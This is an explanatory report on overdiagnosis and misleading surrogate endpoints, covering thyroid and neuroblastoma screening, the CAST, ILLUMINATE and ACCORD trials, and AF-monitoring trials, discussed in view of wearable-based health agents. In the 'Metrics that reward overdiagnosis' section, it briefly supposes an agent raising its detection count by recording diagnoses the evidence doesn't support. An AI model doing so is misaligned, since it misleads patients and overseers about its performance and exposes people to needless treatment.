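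Differences by income also suggest that scans led to overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer. In 2012, incidence was 148.3 per 100,000 in the richest fifth of Koreans and 84.8 in the poorest fifth, and the rich were about twice as likely to have had a scan. Yet death rates were slightly higher among the poor. If the extra cancers found in the rich had been dangerous, the rich should also have had more deaths, unless treatment was saving them. Better treatment could explain part of this pattern, but not why the rich had so many more cases. For lung cancer and stroke, which are harder to overdiagnose, richer people had both fewer cases and fewer deaths.

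In 2014, some Korean doctors publicly criticized thyroid screening, and the press reported their criticism. Thyroid cancer incidence fell from 110.5 per 100,000 in 2013 to 63.5 in 2015. Deaths did not rise, although two years is a short time to judge a slow-growing cancer.

In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) raise a reasonable worry that doctors may be overlooking some high-risk cases now that screening has declined. Among the 434,228 patients they followed, the rate of death from thyroid cancer per 1,000 patient-years was 1.94 for people diagnosed in 2005, 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018.

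Much of this rise would have happened anyway, because when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumors, the remaining patients are sicker on average. But incidence roughly halved, which alone would only double the death rate per patient, and the rate more than tripled. Follow-up ended in 2019, which probably explains some of the rest, because the most aggressive cancers kill soon after diagnosis. Kim and colleagues had no data on tumor stage, so they could not rule out missed cases. They also note that earlier studies found a steady decline in deaths across the whole population.

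South Korea is an extreme case but not the only one. According to ecancer's *Overdiagnosis is a major driver of the thyroid cancer epidemic*, the International Agency for Research on Cancer examined registries in 12 countries and estimated that as many as 50% to 90% of thyroid cancers in women in high-income countries were overdiagnoses.

### Neuroblastoma in Japan, Quebec and Germany

Neuroblastoma looked ideal for screening. Infants with the disease do much better than older children, early tumors are easier to cure, and most of the tumors release substances that a laboratory can measure in urine from a wet diaper. Doctors in Kyoto began testing infants in 1973. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that survival among the city's patients then rose from 17.1% to 72.2%, and that Japan extended the program nationwide in the mid-1980s.

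*Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months* (2016), by Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, compares diagnoses in the Osaka cancer registry before and during screening. Doctors diagnosed neuroblastoma during the first year of life in 3.0 per 100,000 children born in 1975–1979, before screening, and in 17.6 per 100,000 born in 1988–2003, when the program used its most accurate urine test. Diagnoses at ages one to four rose from 6.2 to 7.8 per 100,000, though they should have fallen if screening had caught tumors that would otherwise have appeared later.

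Researchers in Quebec and Germany compared regions that offered neuroblastoma screening with regions that did not. The Quebec program tested infants at three weeks and six months between 1989 and 1994. Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, reports 118 cases against an expected 54.5, with no decrease in advanced disease or deaths. The German researchers suspected that six months was too early, so they tested at one year, and they also found about twice the usual number of cases. After at least ten years of follow-up, neuroblastoma had killed 3.5 per 100,000 children in the German states that offered screening and 3.8 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

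Schilling and colleagues estimated that neuroblastoma screening in Germany overdiagnosed about 7 children per 100,000 tested. It detected the cancer in about 10 per 100,000, so roughly seven in ten diagnoses were probably unnecessary. Some of these children had surgery or chemotherapy. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* lists death from treatment complications among the harms of screening.

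Woods explains why the programs failed. The urine test detected neuroblastoma reasonably well overall, but most of the tumors it found were of a kind that either disappears without treatment or responds well to mild treatment. The deadly tumors often released too little of the measured substances, grew too fast for the test to catch them, or resisted treatment even when small.

Some Japanese evidence favored screening. Katanoda describes a government-funded study in which screened children had 72% lower neuroblastoma mortality than unscreened children. But only about 10% of children missed the test, and they may have differed in other ways that affected their survival. The researchers wanted to check whether these children also died more often from other causes, but the health ministry refused them access to the death certificates. Japan halted the program soon afterward, and Ioka and colleagues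 found no later rise in deaths or advanced disease in Osaka.

### The limits of registry data

When a disease is overdiagnosed, registries show a rise in early-stage cases but no fall in advanced cases and no change in deaths. Neuroblastoma data from three countries, two of which had control regions, closely fit this pattern. The Korean evidence is weaker because the whole country changed at once, but the sharp rise and fall in diagnoses would be hard to explain by a real change in disease.

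Population data can't show which patients were overdiagnosed, and they can miss a modest benefit. The neuroblastoma death rate in Quebec, which offered screening, was 1.11 times Ontario's. With so few deaths, the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 1.92, so screening could have prevented about a third of the deaths or nearly doubled them.

Changes in treatment can also distort before-and-after comparisons. In Osaka, five-year survival for patients aged two to 14 rose from 16% in 1975–1984 to 77% in 2004–2007, after screening had ended. Anyone who compared deaths before and during the program would have credited screening with some of the improvement that came from better treatment. Conversely, a rise in the disease can hide a real benefit from testing. Separating these effects requires comparing people who were offered the test with similar people who were not, over the same period. Random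 assignment is the most reliable way to make the groups similar.

### The arithmetic of one test and of many

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for a disease that 1% of them have. The test flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and 99 of the 9,900 without it. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 90 out of 189, or 48%. If only 0.1% had the disease, the test would produce 9 true positives and about 100 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to 8%.

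Real screening programs produce similar figures. The neuroblastoma urine test had a specificity of about 99.9%, but the National Cancer Institute reports that only 52% of positive results in Quebec and 8.4% in Germany were true positives. Galleri, a blood test for many types of cancer, was the subject of a recent trial of about 142,000 people in England. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer got a false positive, but only about half of those who tested positive turned out to have cancer.

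A biosensor repeats its test, so the chance of a false positive grows over time. Suppose a device runs one check a day with 99.9% specificity, so its false positive rate is a tenth of that of the test above. If the errors on different days are independent, about 31% of healthy people will get at least one false flag in a year (1 − 0.999^365). If the device runs ten independent checks a day, for example on heart rate, temperature and breathing, the share rises to 97%. To keep the yearly share at the single test's 1%, a device running one check a day could raise only one false flag in about 36,000 days.

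However, errors are rarely independent. A loose ring can spoil several metrics on the same night, so the share of healthy people who get a false flag from a device with ten checks would probably be between 31% and 97%. Errors also cluster in particular people. Someone with frequent harmless extra heartbeats may trigger an AF check repeatedly. If 1% of healthy people produced all the false flags, the total would be the same, but each of those people would get about 36 a year.

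A developer can also require confirmation, such as a second flag the next day. If the errors are independent, this eliminates nearly all false alerts. It works less well if the cause of a false alert persists, as a cold or a new medicine might.

| Daily check with 99.9% specificity | Healthy people with a false alert in a year |
|---|---|
| One check, independent errors | 31% |
| Ten checks, independent errors | 97% |
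| One check, all errors in 1% of people | 1% |
| One check plus a second flag the next day, independent errors | 0.04% |
| One check plus a second flag the next day, 30% of new false flags recur | 10% |

Some laboratories screening for neuroblastoma reanalyzed any sample more than two standard deviations above the average for the child's age, and sent the child for further tests only if the second result was more than three above. Reanalyzing a sample can correct a laboratory error, but if bananas or vanilla in the child's diet raised the first result, they will raise the second as well. A fresh sample on another day would be a better check.

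Confirmation also delays true alerts and can miss a condition that comes and goes. Given these tradeoffs, the right alert threshold depends on the objectives.

### Metrics that reward overdiagnosis

The developer of a health agent might reasonably judge it by how many conditions it finds. Overdiagnosis raises this number, and a higher number is easy to publicize. CLP's *NHS Cancer Screening Trial Shows Reduction in Late-Stage Diagnoses* led with a "four-fold" increase in cancer detection in the Galleri trial, which had missed its main goal. An agent could also raise the count by recording diagnoses that the evidence doesn't support. In a simulation in *Artificial Epidemiology* (2026), feedback from such records amplified the distortion 17 to 21 times over five cycles. The simulation used only synthetic patients, so it illustrates a mechanism but gives no estimate for real clinics.

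Stage at detection can also be a misleading proxy, even though screening is meant to find cancer early. The extra harmless tumors that screening finds are nearly all early ones, so they improve the average stage without preventing any late diagnoses. In the Korean sample, the share of thyroid cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body fell from 5.4% to 1.3%, but the number of cancers that had spread this far did not fall per 100,000 people.

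The Galleri trial used a better measure, the number of stage 3 and 4 cancers among everyone in each group. Doctors found more stage 1 and 2 cancers in the tested group but no fewer at stages 3 and 4 combined. The trial's supporters emphasize stage 4 alone. In a statement from NHS-Galleri, Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, called a reduction of more than 20% "clinically meaningful". Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, reports the published figure as 14%, which was not statistically significant, and adds that the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths. A real reduction in stage 4 cancer would be encouraging, but it would still be a surrogate endpoint, like the count of advanced breast cancers that Prentice doubted could replace deaths as an endpoint.

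Survival after diagnosis is a worse measure than either of these, because lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis all inflate it. A developer that compared its users' survival with that of patients who had gone to a doctor with symptoms would probably find a large apparent benefit even if the device did nothing.

User testimony has the same flaw and is more persuasive. South Korean doctors diagnosed about 28,000 more people with thyroid cancer in 2012 than in 2006, but deaths did not fall. Most of those additional patients could sincerely say a scan had saved them. A company that collects stories from grateful users will therefore get more of them if its device overdiagnoses more people.

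### The case for continuous data

Personal baselines can prevent both false alerts and missed cases. Suppose a device sends an alert whenever resting heart rate exceeds 90. A healthy woman whose rate is always 92 would get a false alert every night, while a man whose normal rate is 50 could reach 70 with a serious infection and get none. A device that compared each reading with the person's own baseline would alert him but not her.

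Baselines and confirmation work well together because they remove different errors. A baseline removes errors caused by stable traits, which repeating the measurement would not fix. Confirmation over several nights removes errors with passing causes, such as wine with dinner. Together they could plausibly make a month of mediocre readings more specific than one good reading in a clinic. They could still raise false alarms over lasting but harmless changes, such as a new medicine, and miss disease that was present when the person first wore the device, since it would become part of the baseline.

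Repeated measurement might reduce the harm from overdiagnosis by letting doctors watch a mild condition and treat it only if it gets worse. Part of the difficulty is that patients can be reluctant to leave a cancer untreated. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, offered patients with small thyroid tumors regular scans instead of surgery, and few accepted. "It is always hard once you say someone has cancer," Welch told the ASCO Post. But attitudes can change. In South Korea, the share of thyroid cancer patients who had no thyroid surgery rose from 7.9% in 2012 to 14.9% in 2018, and surgeons increasingly removed only part of the gland.

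Some screening does save lives. In the US National Lung Screening Trial (results published in 2011), yearly CT scans reduced lung cancer deaths by 20% compared with chest X-rays among people with a history of heavy smoking. The participants had a high risk of a cancer that usually kills but that surgeons can often remove at an early stage. Most people who buy a smartwatch have a much lower risk of the conditions it screens for. For AF, the benefit depends on whether the brief episodes that only a continuous monitor can catch cause enough strokes to justify years of anticoagulants. Randomized trials have tested this directly.

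## Drug trials in which the marker improved and patients did not

A health agent that finds an abnormal measurement will often try to bring it back to normal, as doctors have done for decades. In three large randomized trials, the treatment improved the measurement, but more patients died in the treatment group than in the comparison group.

### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythm continuously in the late 1960s. The monitors picked up premature ventricular beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors suspected these beats could lead to lethal rhythms, so they gave drugs to suppress the extra beats. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, they did so for two decades without good evidence that it helped.

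The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the patients were 61 years old on average and mostly men. They had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable ECG recorder, with few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients whose marker responded, meaning that the drugs suppressed their extra beats, entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

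NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs early because of these deaths. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, CAST-II, and ended that early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an article on the design of both trials, says they ended CAST-II because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine and a long-term benefit had come to look unlikely.

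All three drugs block sodium channels, which heart cells use to pass on the electrical signal for each beat. Near the scar from a heart attack, these channels already work poorly and the signal travels slowly. Blocking them further may set off a lethal rhythm. According to *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels Enhances the Proarrhythmic Effect*, researchers still disagree about whether the drugs killed patients this way or by weakening the heart's pumping. Both probably contributed, since the drug group had more deaths from abnormal rhythms (43 against 16) and more from other heart problems (17 against 5). Either way, the drugs affected survival by a route that did not involve the marker, which is the simplest form of the surrogate paradox.

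The harm also came with almost no warning, since fainting, heart failure and dangerous but non-fatal rhythms were about equally common in both groups. A health agent reading the ECG would have recorded fewer extra beats and nothing alarming until the patient died. Doctors could not have noticed the harm from their own experience either, because a doctor with 20 such patients would expect about one death in 10 months without the drugs and about two with them.

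### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

LDL and HDL are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. Heart attacks are more common in people with high LDL cholesterol and less common in people with high HDL cholesterol, so drug companies looked for ways to raise HDL. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported the main trial, ILLUMINATE, which enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart attack and stroke. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 24.9%. Judged by both markers, torcetrapib looked like an excellent drug.

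Pfizer halted the trial in December 2006, after an interim analysis found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it, according to MDedge. The company had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but the median follow-up was 550 days. In the final analysis, the death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher.

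Torcetrapib had effects unrelated to cholesterol. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium. Barter and colleagues could not identify the cause of the deaths or rule out harm from blocking CETP itself. Later researchers have mostly attributed the harm to this particular drug rather than to blocking CETP. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* examined about 200 blood proteins whose levels changed during three months of treatment in the trial. Genetic evidence suggested that changes in blood fats could explain about 70 of these changes. The remaining 130 or so may be side effects.

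Other companies tried to raise HDL with fewer side effects, but most of their CETP inhibitors had no benefit, so side effects do not seem to have been the whole problem. The exception was anacetrapib, which raised HDL by 104% and modestly reduced cardiovascular events over about four years. *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* attributes even this benefit to a fall in the other kinds of cholesterol. It adds that people who inherit less active CETP have fewer cardiovascular events because their LDL is lower. High HDL therefore seems to indicate low risk without causing it. A newer CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, lowers LDL much more strongly. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Sets PREVAIL Interim Analysis for Q4 2026* reports that its maker expects interim results from an outcomes trial in early 2027.

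In ILLUMINATE, unlike in CAST, blood pressure and potassium both worsened while patients were still alive, so an agent that tracked measures beyond its target could have raised an alarm.

### Glucose lowered toward normal

CAST and ILLUMINATE tested particular drugs, but the Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes trial (ACCORD) tested a target and let doctors choose how to reach it, which is closer to how a health agent would work.

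*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) describes 10,251 patients with an average age of 62 and a median HbA1c of 8.1%. About a third had had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack, and the rest had other risk factors. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0%, which is normal for people without diabetes, in the intensive group and 7.0% to 7.9% in the standard group. Within a year, the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%, respectively. According to NIH's *ACCORD Clinical Trial Publishes Results* (2008), 52% of the intensive group took three oral drugs plus insulin, compared with 16% of the standard group.

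The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years instead of the planned 5.6. By then 257 patients had died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, a 22% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). Hoogwerf (2008), in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, gives the rates as 14 and 11 deaths per 1,000 patients a year, a difference too small for any single clinic to have detected.

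The intensive group also had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, 186 against 235. A company that tracked only those would have reported a success and missed the increase in deaths, even though it was tracking a real patient outcome. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) found that intensive treatment no longer had a clear effect on total deaths after a median of 8.8 years, though cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher in the intensive group.

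One explanation is that doctors pushed glucose below the range where lowering it helps. Observational studies had found lower risk at lower glucose levels, even well below the threshold for diabetes, but people with normal glucose usually maintain it without taking several glucose-lowering drugs. Severe hypoglycemia was also about three times as common in the intensive group.

Other evidence fits this explanation poorly. NEJM Journal Watch reports that hypoglycemia accounted for few of the deaths. *Epidemiologic relationships between A1C and all-cause mortality* found that intensive treatment appeared to raise the risk of death only in patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. The harm may therefore have come from repeatedly adding treatment for patients whose glucose stayed high. But this analysis grouped patients by their response rather than by random assignment, and those who responded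 badly may have been sicker from the start. Weight gain and drug interactions are other possible causes. A 2026 analysis of a Japanese trial, *Search for the glycated hemoglobin target minimizing mortality*, notes that nobody has found a conclusive reason.

Two similar trials, ADVANCE and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT), make the simple explanation even less likely. In both trials, the differences in deaths were small enough to be due to chance. The figures below come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

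| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Median HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Median HbA1c reached, intensive vs standard | 6.4% vs 7.5% | 6.4% vs 7.0% | 6.9% vs 8.4% |
| Severe hypoglycemia, intensive vs standard | 16.2% vs 5.1% | 2.7% vs 1.0% | 21.1% vs 9.9% |
| Deaths with intensive treatment | 22% more | 7% fewer | 6.5% more |

Patients in ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c as those in ACCORD without extra deaths. They started closer to the target and had far fewer episodes of severe hypoglycemia. An HbA1c of 6.4% was evidently not dangerous in itself, and the patients and the treatment used to reach it probably mattered more. This points to a risk with agents that add treatment until they hit a target, because they will give the most aggressive treatment to the patients who respond least.

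### Markers that have held up

Some markers have a much better record. In a 2016 *Lancet* paper, Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials of blood pressure treatment. A 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure was associated with about 20% fewer major cardiovascular events and 13% fewer deaths. The drug classes differed in their effects, however, and beta blockers prevented fewer strokes than the others. By the same relationship, the rise in blood pressure from torcetrapib would predict about 13% more cardiovascular events, only half the increase in ILLUMINATE.

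LDL cholesterol has similar support as a marker when statins lower it. In 2010, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration combined 26 trials with about 170,000 participants. Each reduction of 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) was associated with about 22% fewer major vascular events and 10% fewer deaths.

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is a good surrogate for patient outcomes because the virus causes the disease and the drugs attack the virus. In the 1997 trial ACTG 320, researchers added the antiviral indinavir to two older drugs. The three-drug combination suppressed the virus better, and 6% of patients taking it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those taking only the two older drugs.

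In all three cases, the marker is part of the process that causes the harm. Drugs with quite different mechanisms lower blood pressure and prevent strokes, so a side effect of one drug is unlikely to explain the benefit.

### How researchers test a surrogate across trials

Patients with better markers may live longer only because they were healthier to begin with. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing whole trials. Each trial uses a randomized comparison to estimate the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome. Researchers can then plot one effect against the other for many trials and fit a line.

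Baechle, Scherler and colleagues (2022), in *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, apply three criteria that Daniels and Hughes proposed for this line:

- The line slopes, so that larger effects on the marker go with larger effects on the outcome.
- The line passes through zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the marker has none on the outcome.
- The correlation is 1, so that the marker predicts the outcome exactly.

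The second criterion is easy to overlook. Suppose each one-point improvement in a marker goes with 10% fewer deaths, but the line starts at 5% more deaths when the marker doesn't change. A drug that improves the marker by half a point would then not reduce deaths.

No real marker achieves a correlation of 1, so agencies accept less. Germany's health technology institute considers a surrogate reliable if the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. At 0.85, the marker explains 72% of the variation in outcomes between trials, so a new drug could still help patients less than its effect on the marker predicts. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* ranks correlation across trials above a plausible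 mechanism or an association among patients, both of which HDL had before ILLUMINATE.

Baechle and colleagues compared effects on HbA1c and on deaths in 205 trials of diabetes drugs. The correlation was almost exactly zero, and HbA1c met none of the three criteria. They conclude that the data rule out any clinically useful relation between HbA1c and the absolute risk of death. That seems too strong, because half of the trials lasted 26 weeks or less and only about 0.3% of participants died. The data are still compatible with a drop of 0.117 percentage points in the risk of death for each one-point reduction in HbA1c, which would be more than a third of the deaths.

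They also left out the large cardiovascular outcome trials. Another meta-analysis, which covered those trials, found a correlation of 0.88 between reductions in HbA1c and reductions in major cardiac events. Baechle and colleagues argue that the newer drugs protect the heart in some way unrelated to glucose. If they are right, an agent could not expect the same benefit from lowering HbA1c with an older drug.

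Most surrogates in regulatory use have had less scrutiny than HbA1c. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) examined 37 markers that the FDA lists as acceptable for approving drugs for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no meta-analysis of trials that linked the marker to an outcome. The meta-analyses of the other 15 covered 109 marker-outcome pairs. They reported a correlation for 59 of these pairs, and it was at least 0.85 for only 10. Nobody has properly tested most of the remaining markers, so these results don't show that they are bad.

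Drugs approved on surrogates aren't always tested later on patient outcomes. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets companies sell a drug based on promising surrogate results and requires a further trial to confirm the benefit. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes 50 such approvals outside cancer between 2013 and 2024. The FDA later converted 19 to regular approval, 10 of them based on surrogates again. But the agency sometimes insists on evidence from patient outcomes. IBTimes UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug Despite 48% Reduction in Risk* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab, which had reduced the risk of progression or death by 48%, because the data did not sufficiently prove that patients lived longer.

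### Marker, treatment and patient together

Prentice pointed out that a marker's validity depends on the treatment, and it also depends on the patients. In the trials below, the same marker improved, but the results were opposite or very different.

| Marker | Patients benefited | Patients did not benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | Semaglutide in people with heart disease: 20% fewer major cardiovascular events (SELECT, 2023) | Sibutramine in people at high cardiovascular risk: 16% more major cardiovascular events (SCOUT, 2010) |
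| Resting heart rate | Ivabradine in heart failure: 18% fewer cardiovascular deaths or hospital admissions for heart failure (SHIFT, 2010) | Ivabradine in stable coronary disease without heart failure: no fewer cardiovascular deaths or heart attacks (SIGNIFY, 2014) |
| CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in HIV | Indinavir added to two antivirals: about half as many cases of AIDS or death (ACTG 320, 1997) | Interleukin-2 added to antivirals: no fewer serious infections or deaths (ESPRIT and SILCAAT, 2009) |

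Ivabradine is the most useful of these examples for health agents because the drug and the marker are the same in both columns and only the patients differ. An agent that learned from heart failure patients that a lower heart rate is better would be wrong about many other people with heart disease.

An agent also cannot safely assume that two drugs with good results separately will have good results together. Hoogwerf describes a British trial, UKPDS, in which obese patients on metformin had 13.5 deaths per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 20.6 on conventional treatment. The same trial included 587 patients whose glucose was rising on a sulfonylurea, another diabetes drug. Those who added metformin had 30.3 deaths per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 19.1 among those who stayed on the sulfonylurea alone. The group was small, and Hoogwerf warns against firm conclusions.

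The trials that Baechle and colleagues analyzed covered nine classes of diabetes drug, which can form 36 pairs and 84 sets of three, not counting different doses or added diets. Researchers will never run outcome trials of all these combinations. Doctors also prescribe untested combinations, as they did in ACCORD, but one doctor's unusual choice affects a few patients, while an agent could recommend the same choice to millions.

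### Trial evidence for wearable metrics

Few of the metrics on a watch or ring have trial evidence linking a change in the metric to a change in patient outcomes, and the evidence that exists is mixed. Suppressing extra heartbeats did not improve outcomes in CAST, and trials of ivabradine, which lowers resting heart rate, had conflicting results.

Some watches now estimate breathing pauses during sleep. SERVE-HF, a trial published in 2015, tested a ventilator mask in 1,325 people with heart failure and central sleep apnea, in which the brain intermittently stops signaling the body to breathe. The mask nearly eliminated the pauses, but cardiovascular deaths rose by 34%. A later analysis, *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients*, did not find that fast abnormal rhythms explained the deaths, which occurred both day and night. It also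 notes that a different kind of mask suppressed the pauses in another trial without affecting mortality. The SERVE-HF result doesn't apply to obstructive sleep apnea, in which the airway closes, but an agent that counted pauses without knowing their cause could confuse the two conditions.

The evidence for step counts is more encouraging. In two British trials, inactive adults received pedometers and walking plans, and a follow-up published in 2019 found that they had fewer new cardiovascular events and fractures over four years. The number of cardiovascular events was small, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The trials also tested whole walking programs, so they don't show that every way of raising a step count works equally well.

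The evidence for heart rate variability and sleep stages is mainly correlational. For example, people with higher variability after a heart attack tend to live longer. But AF makes the gaps between beats more variable, so an agent rewarded for raising variability could count the onset of AF as an improvement unless its software excluded irregular rhythms. Laboratories define sleep stages largely by brain waves, while a ring infers them from movement and pulse, so a treatment that slowed the pulse might change the estimate without changing sleep.

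Readiness scores would be the hardest to validate because a manufacturer can change their inputs and weights in a software update, and earlier trials may then no longer apply.

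## Randomized trials of continuous heart-rhythm monitoring

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is unusual among the conditions a watch can detect because doctors have a drug that clearly works in many patients. During AF, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, so blood can pool there and form a clot, which causes a stroke if it travels to the brain. In trials of people whose AF was diagnosed in the ordinary way, warfarin, the standard anticoagulant for decades, prevented almost two-thirds of strokes. Newer drugs called direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs) work at least as well and cause less bleeding in the brain.

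Monitoring people who feel well is meant to extend this benefit to them. The sensor detects AF, a doctor prescribes an anticoagulant, and the person avoids a stroke. Diagnoses and prescriptions appear in medical records within months, but strokes take years to count. This makes AF diagnoses a tempting proxy, though a few trials have counted strokes.

### LOOP

LOOP, a Danish trial published in 2021, came closest to monitoring people all the time. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* (Diederichsen, Frederiksen et al., 2022) describes its design. The 6,004 participants were at least 70 years old and had no known AF, but each had at least one of high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure or an earlier stroke. Researchers randomly assigned 1,501 of them to an implanted loop recorder and the other 4,503 to usual care. The recorder is a small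 device under the skin of the chest that monitors heart rhythm day and night. Staff checked the recordings daily, and doctors recommended an anticoagulant after any episode of AF lasting six minutes or more.

The table gives the results after about five years. Most of the figures come from *Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation in adults aged ≥ 65* (Mansour, Hussein and Foda, 2026), a review of nine trials. An embolism here is a clot that lodges somewhere other than the brain.

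| | Loop recorder | Usual care | Difference per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% | 196 more |
| Anticoagulant started | 29.7% | 13.1% | 165 more |
| Stroke or embolism | 4.5% | 5.6% | 11 fewer |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% | 9 more |

The monitors clearly increased diagnoses and prescriptions, but the other two differences could be due to chance. The rate of stroke or embolism was 20% lower with monitoring, with a confidence interval from 39% lower to 5% higher.

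A count of all strokes can hide a benefit if monitoring mainly prevents the worst ones. Diederichsen and colleagues looked separately at strokes that killed people or left them disabled. These occurred in 1.5% of the monitored group and 2.2% of the usual-care group. The rate was 31% lower with monitoring, but again chance could explain the difference (95% confidence interval 56% lower to 9% higher). They chose this analysis after the trial ended, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

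Most of the strokes in LOOP probably had little to do with AF. In the usual-care group, 249 people had a stroke, and a neurologist traced only 30 of these to a clot from the heart. Another 63 appeared to come from clots of unknown source. Preventing the first 30 would have cut the total by 12%, and preventing the other 63 as well would have cut it by 37%. In the monitored group, 48 of the 66 people who had a stroke had no AF diagnosis by the day it happened. Of the 17 whose AF had been found earlier, 16 had already started an anticoagulant, so doctors had mostly acted on what the monitors found.

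More than half of the difference in strokes between the two groups came from types of stroke that AF does not usually cause. This makes it more likely that chance contributed to the 20% figure, although the neurologist may have classified strokes partly by whether the patient was known to have AF.

### Bleeding and quality of life in LOOP

Bleeding rose soon after monitoring began. *The impact of screening-detected atrial fibrillation and associated outcomes* (Kongebro, Kronborg and colleagues, 2025) gives yearly counts for LOOP's first three years. In the first year, when the recorders found most of the new AF, 18 monitored people (1.2%) had a major bleed, compared with 20 (0.4%) in the much larger usual-care group. That is about eight more bleeds per 1,000 people, but only about one fewer stroke. In the second and third years, the groups bled at similar rates. The numbers are small, and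 researchers may have missed a few bleeds in the usual-care group because they mostly telephoned those people but saw the monitored group in person each year.

Kongebro and colleagues also studied quality of life, using a questionnaire on which 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. Among people diagnosed with AF, the average score fell from 0.87 to 0.85 in the monitored group and from 0.83 to 0.79 in the usual-care group. They conclude that AF found by screening had little negative impact compared with AF found in the usual way.

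This comparison has the same flaw as comparing survival after diagnosis. By the third year, 28% of the monitored group had an AF diagnosis, compared with 6% of the usual-care group, and the extra cases were mostly mild ones that usual care had missed. Comparing people who had no AF, stroke or major bleed is more useful. Their score fell from 0.88 to 0.84 in both groups, so carrying a heart monitor for three years doesn't seem to have made them feel worse.

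### Handheld recorders, patches and watches

Other trials monitored people for shorter periods with devices that nobody had to implant.

| Trial | People | Monitoring | AF, monitored vs usual care | Stroke, monitored vs usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKESTOP (Sweden) | 28,768 | Handheld ECG, two weeks | 3.0% of those who took part had new AF | Ischemic stroke 8% lower, not significant |
| GUARD-AF (US) | 11,905 | ECG patch, two weeks | 5.0% vs 3.3% | 0.7% vs 0.6% |
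| AMALFI (UK) | 5,040 | ECG patch, two weeks | 6.8% vs 5.4% | 2.7% vs 2.5% |
| EQUAL (Netherlands) | 437 | Apple Watch, six months | 9.6% vs 2.3% | Too small to compare |

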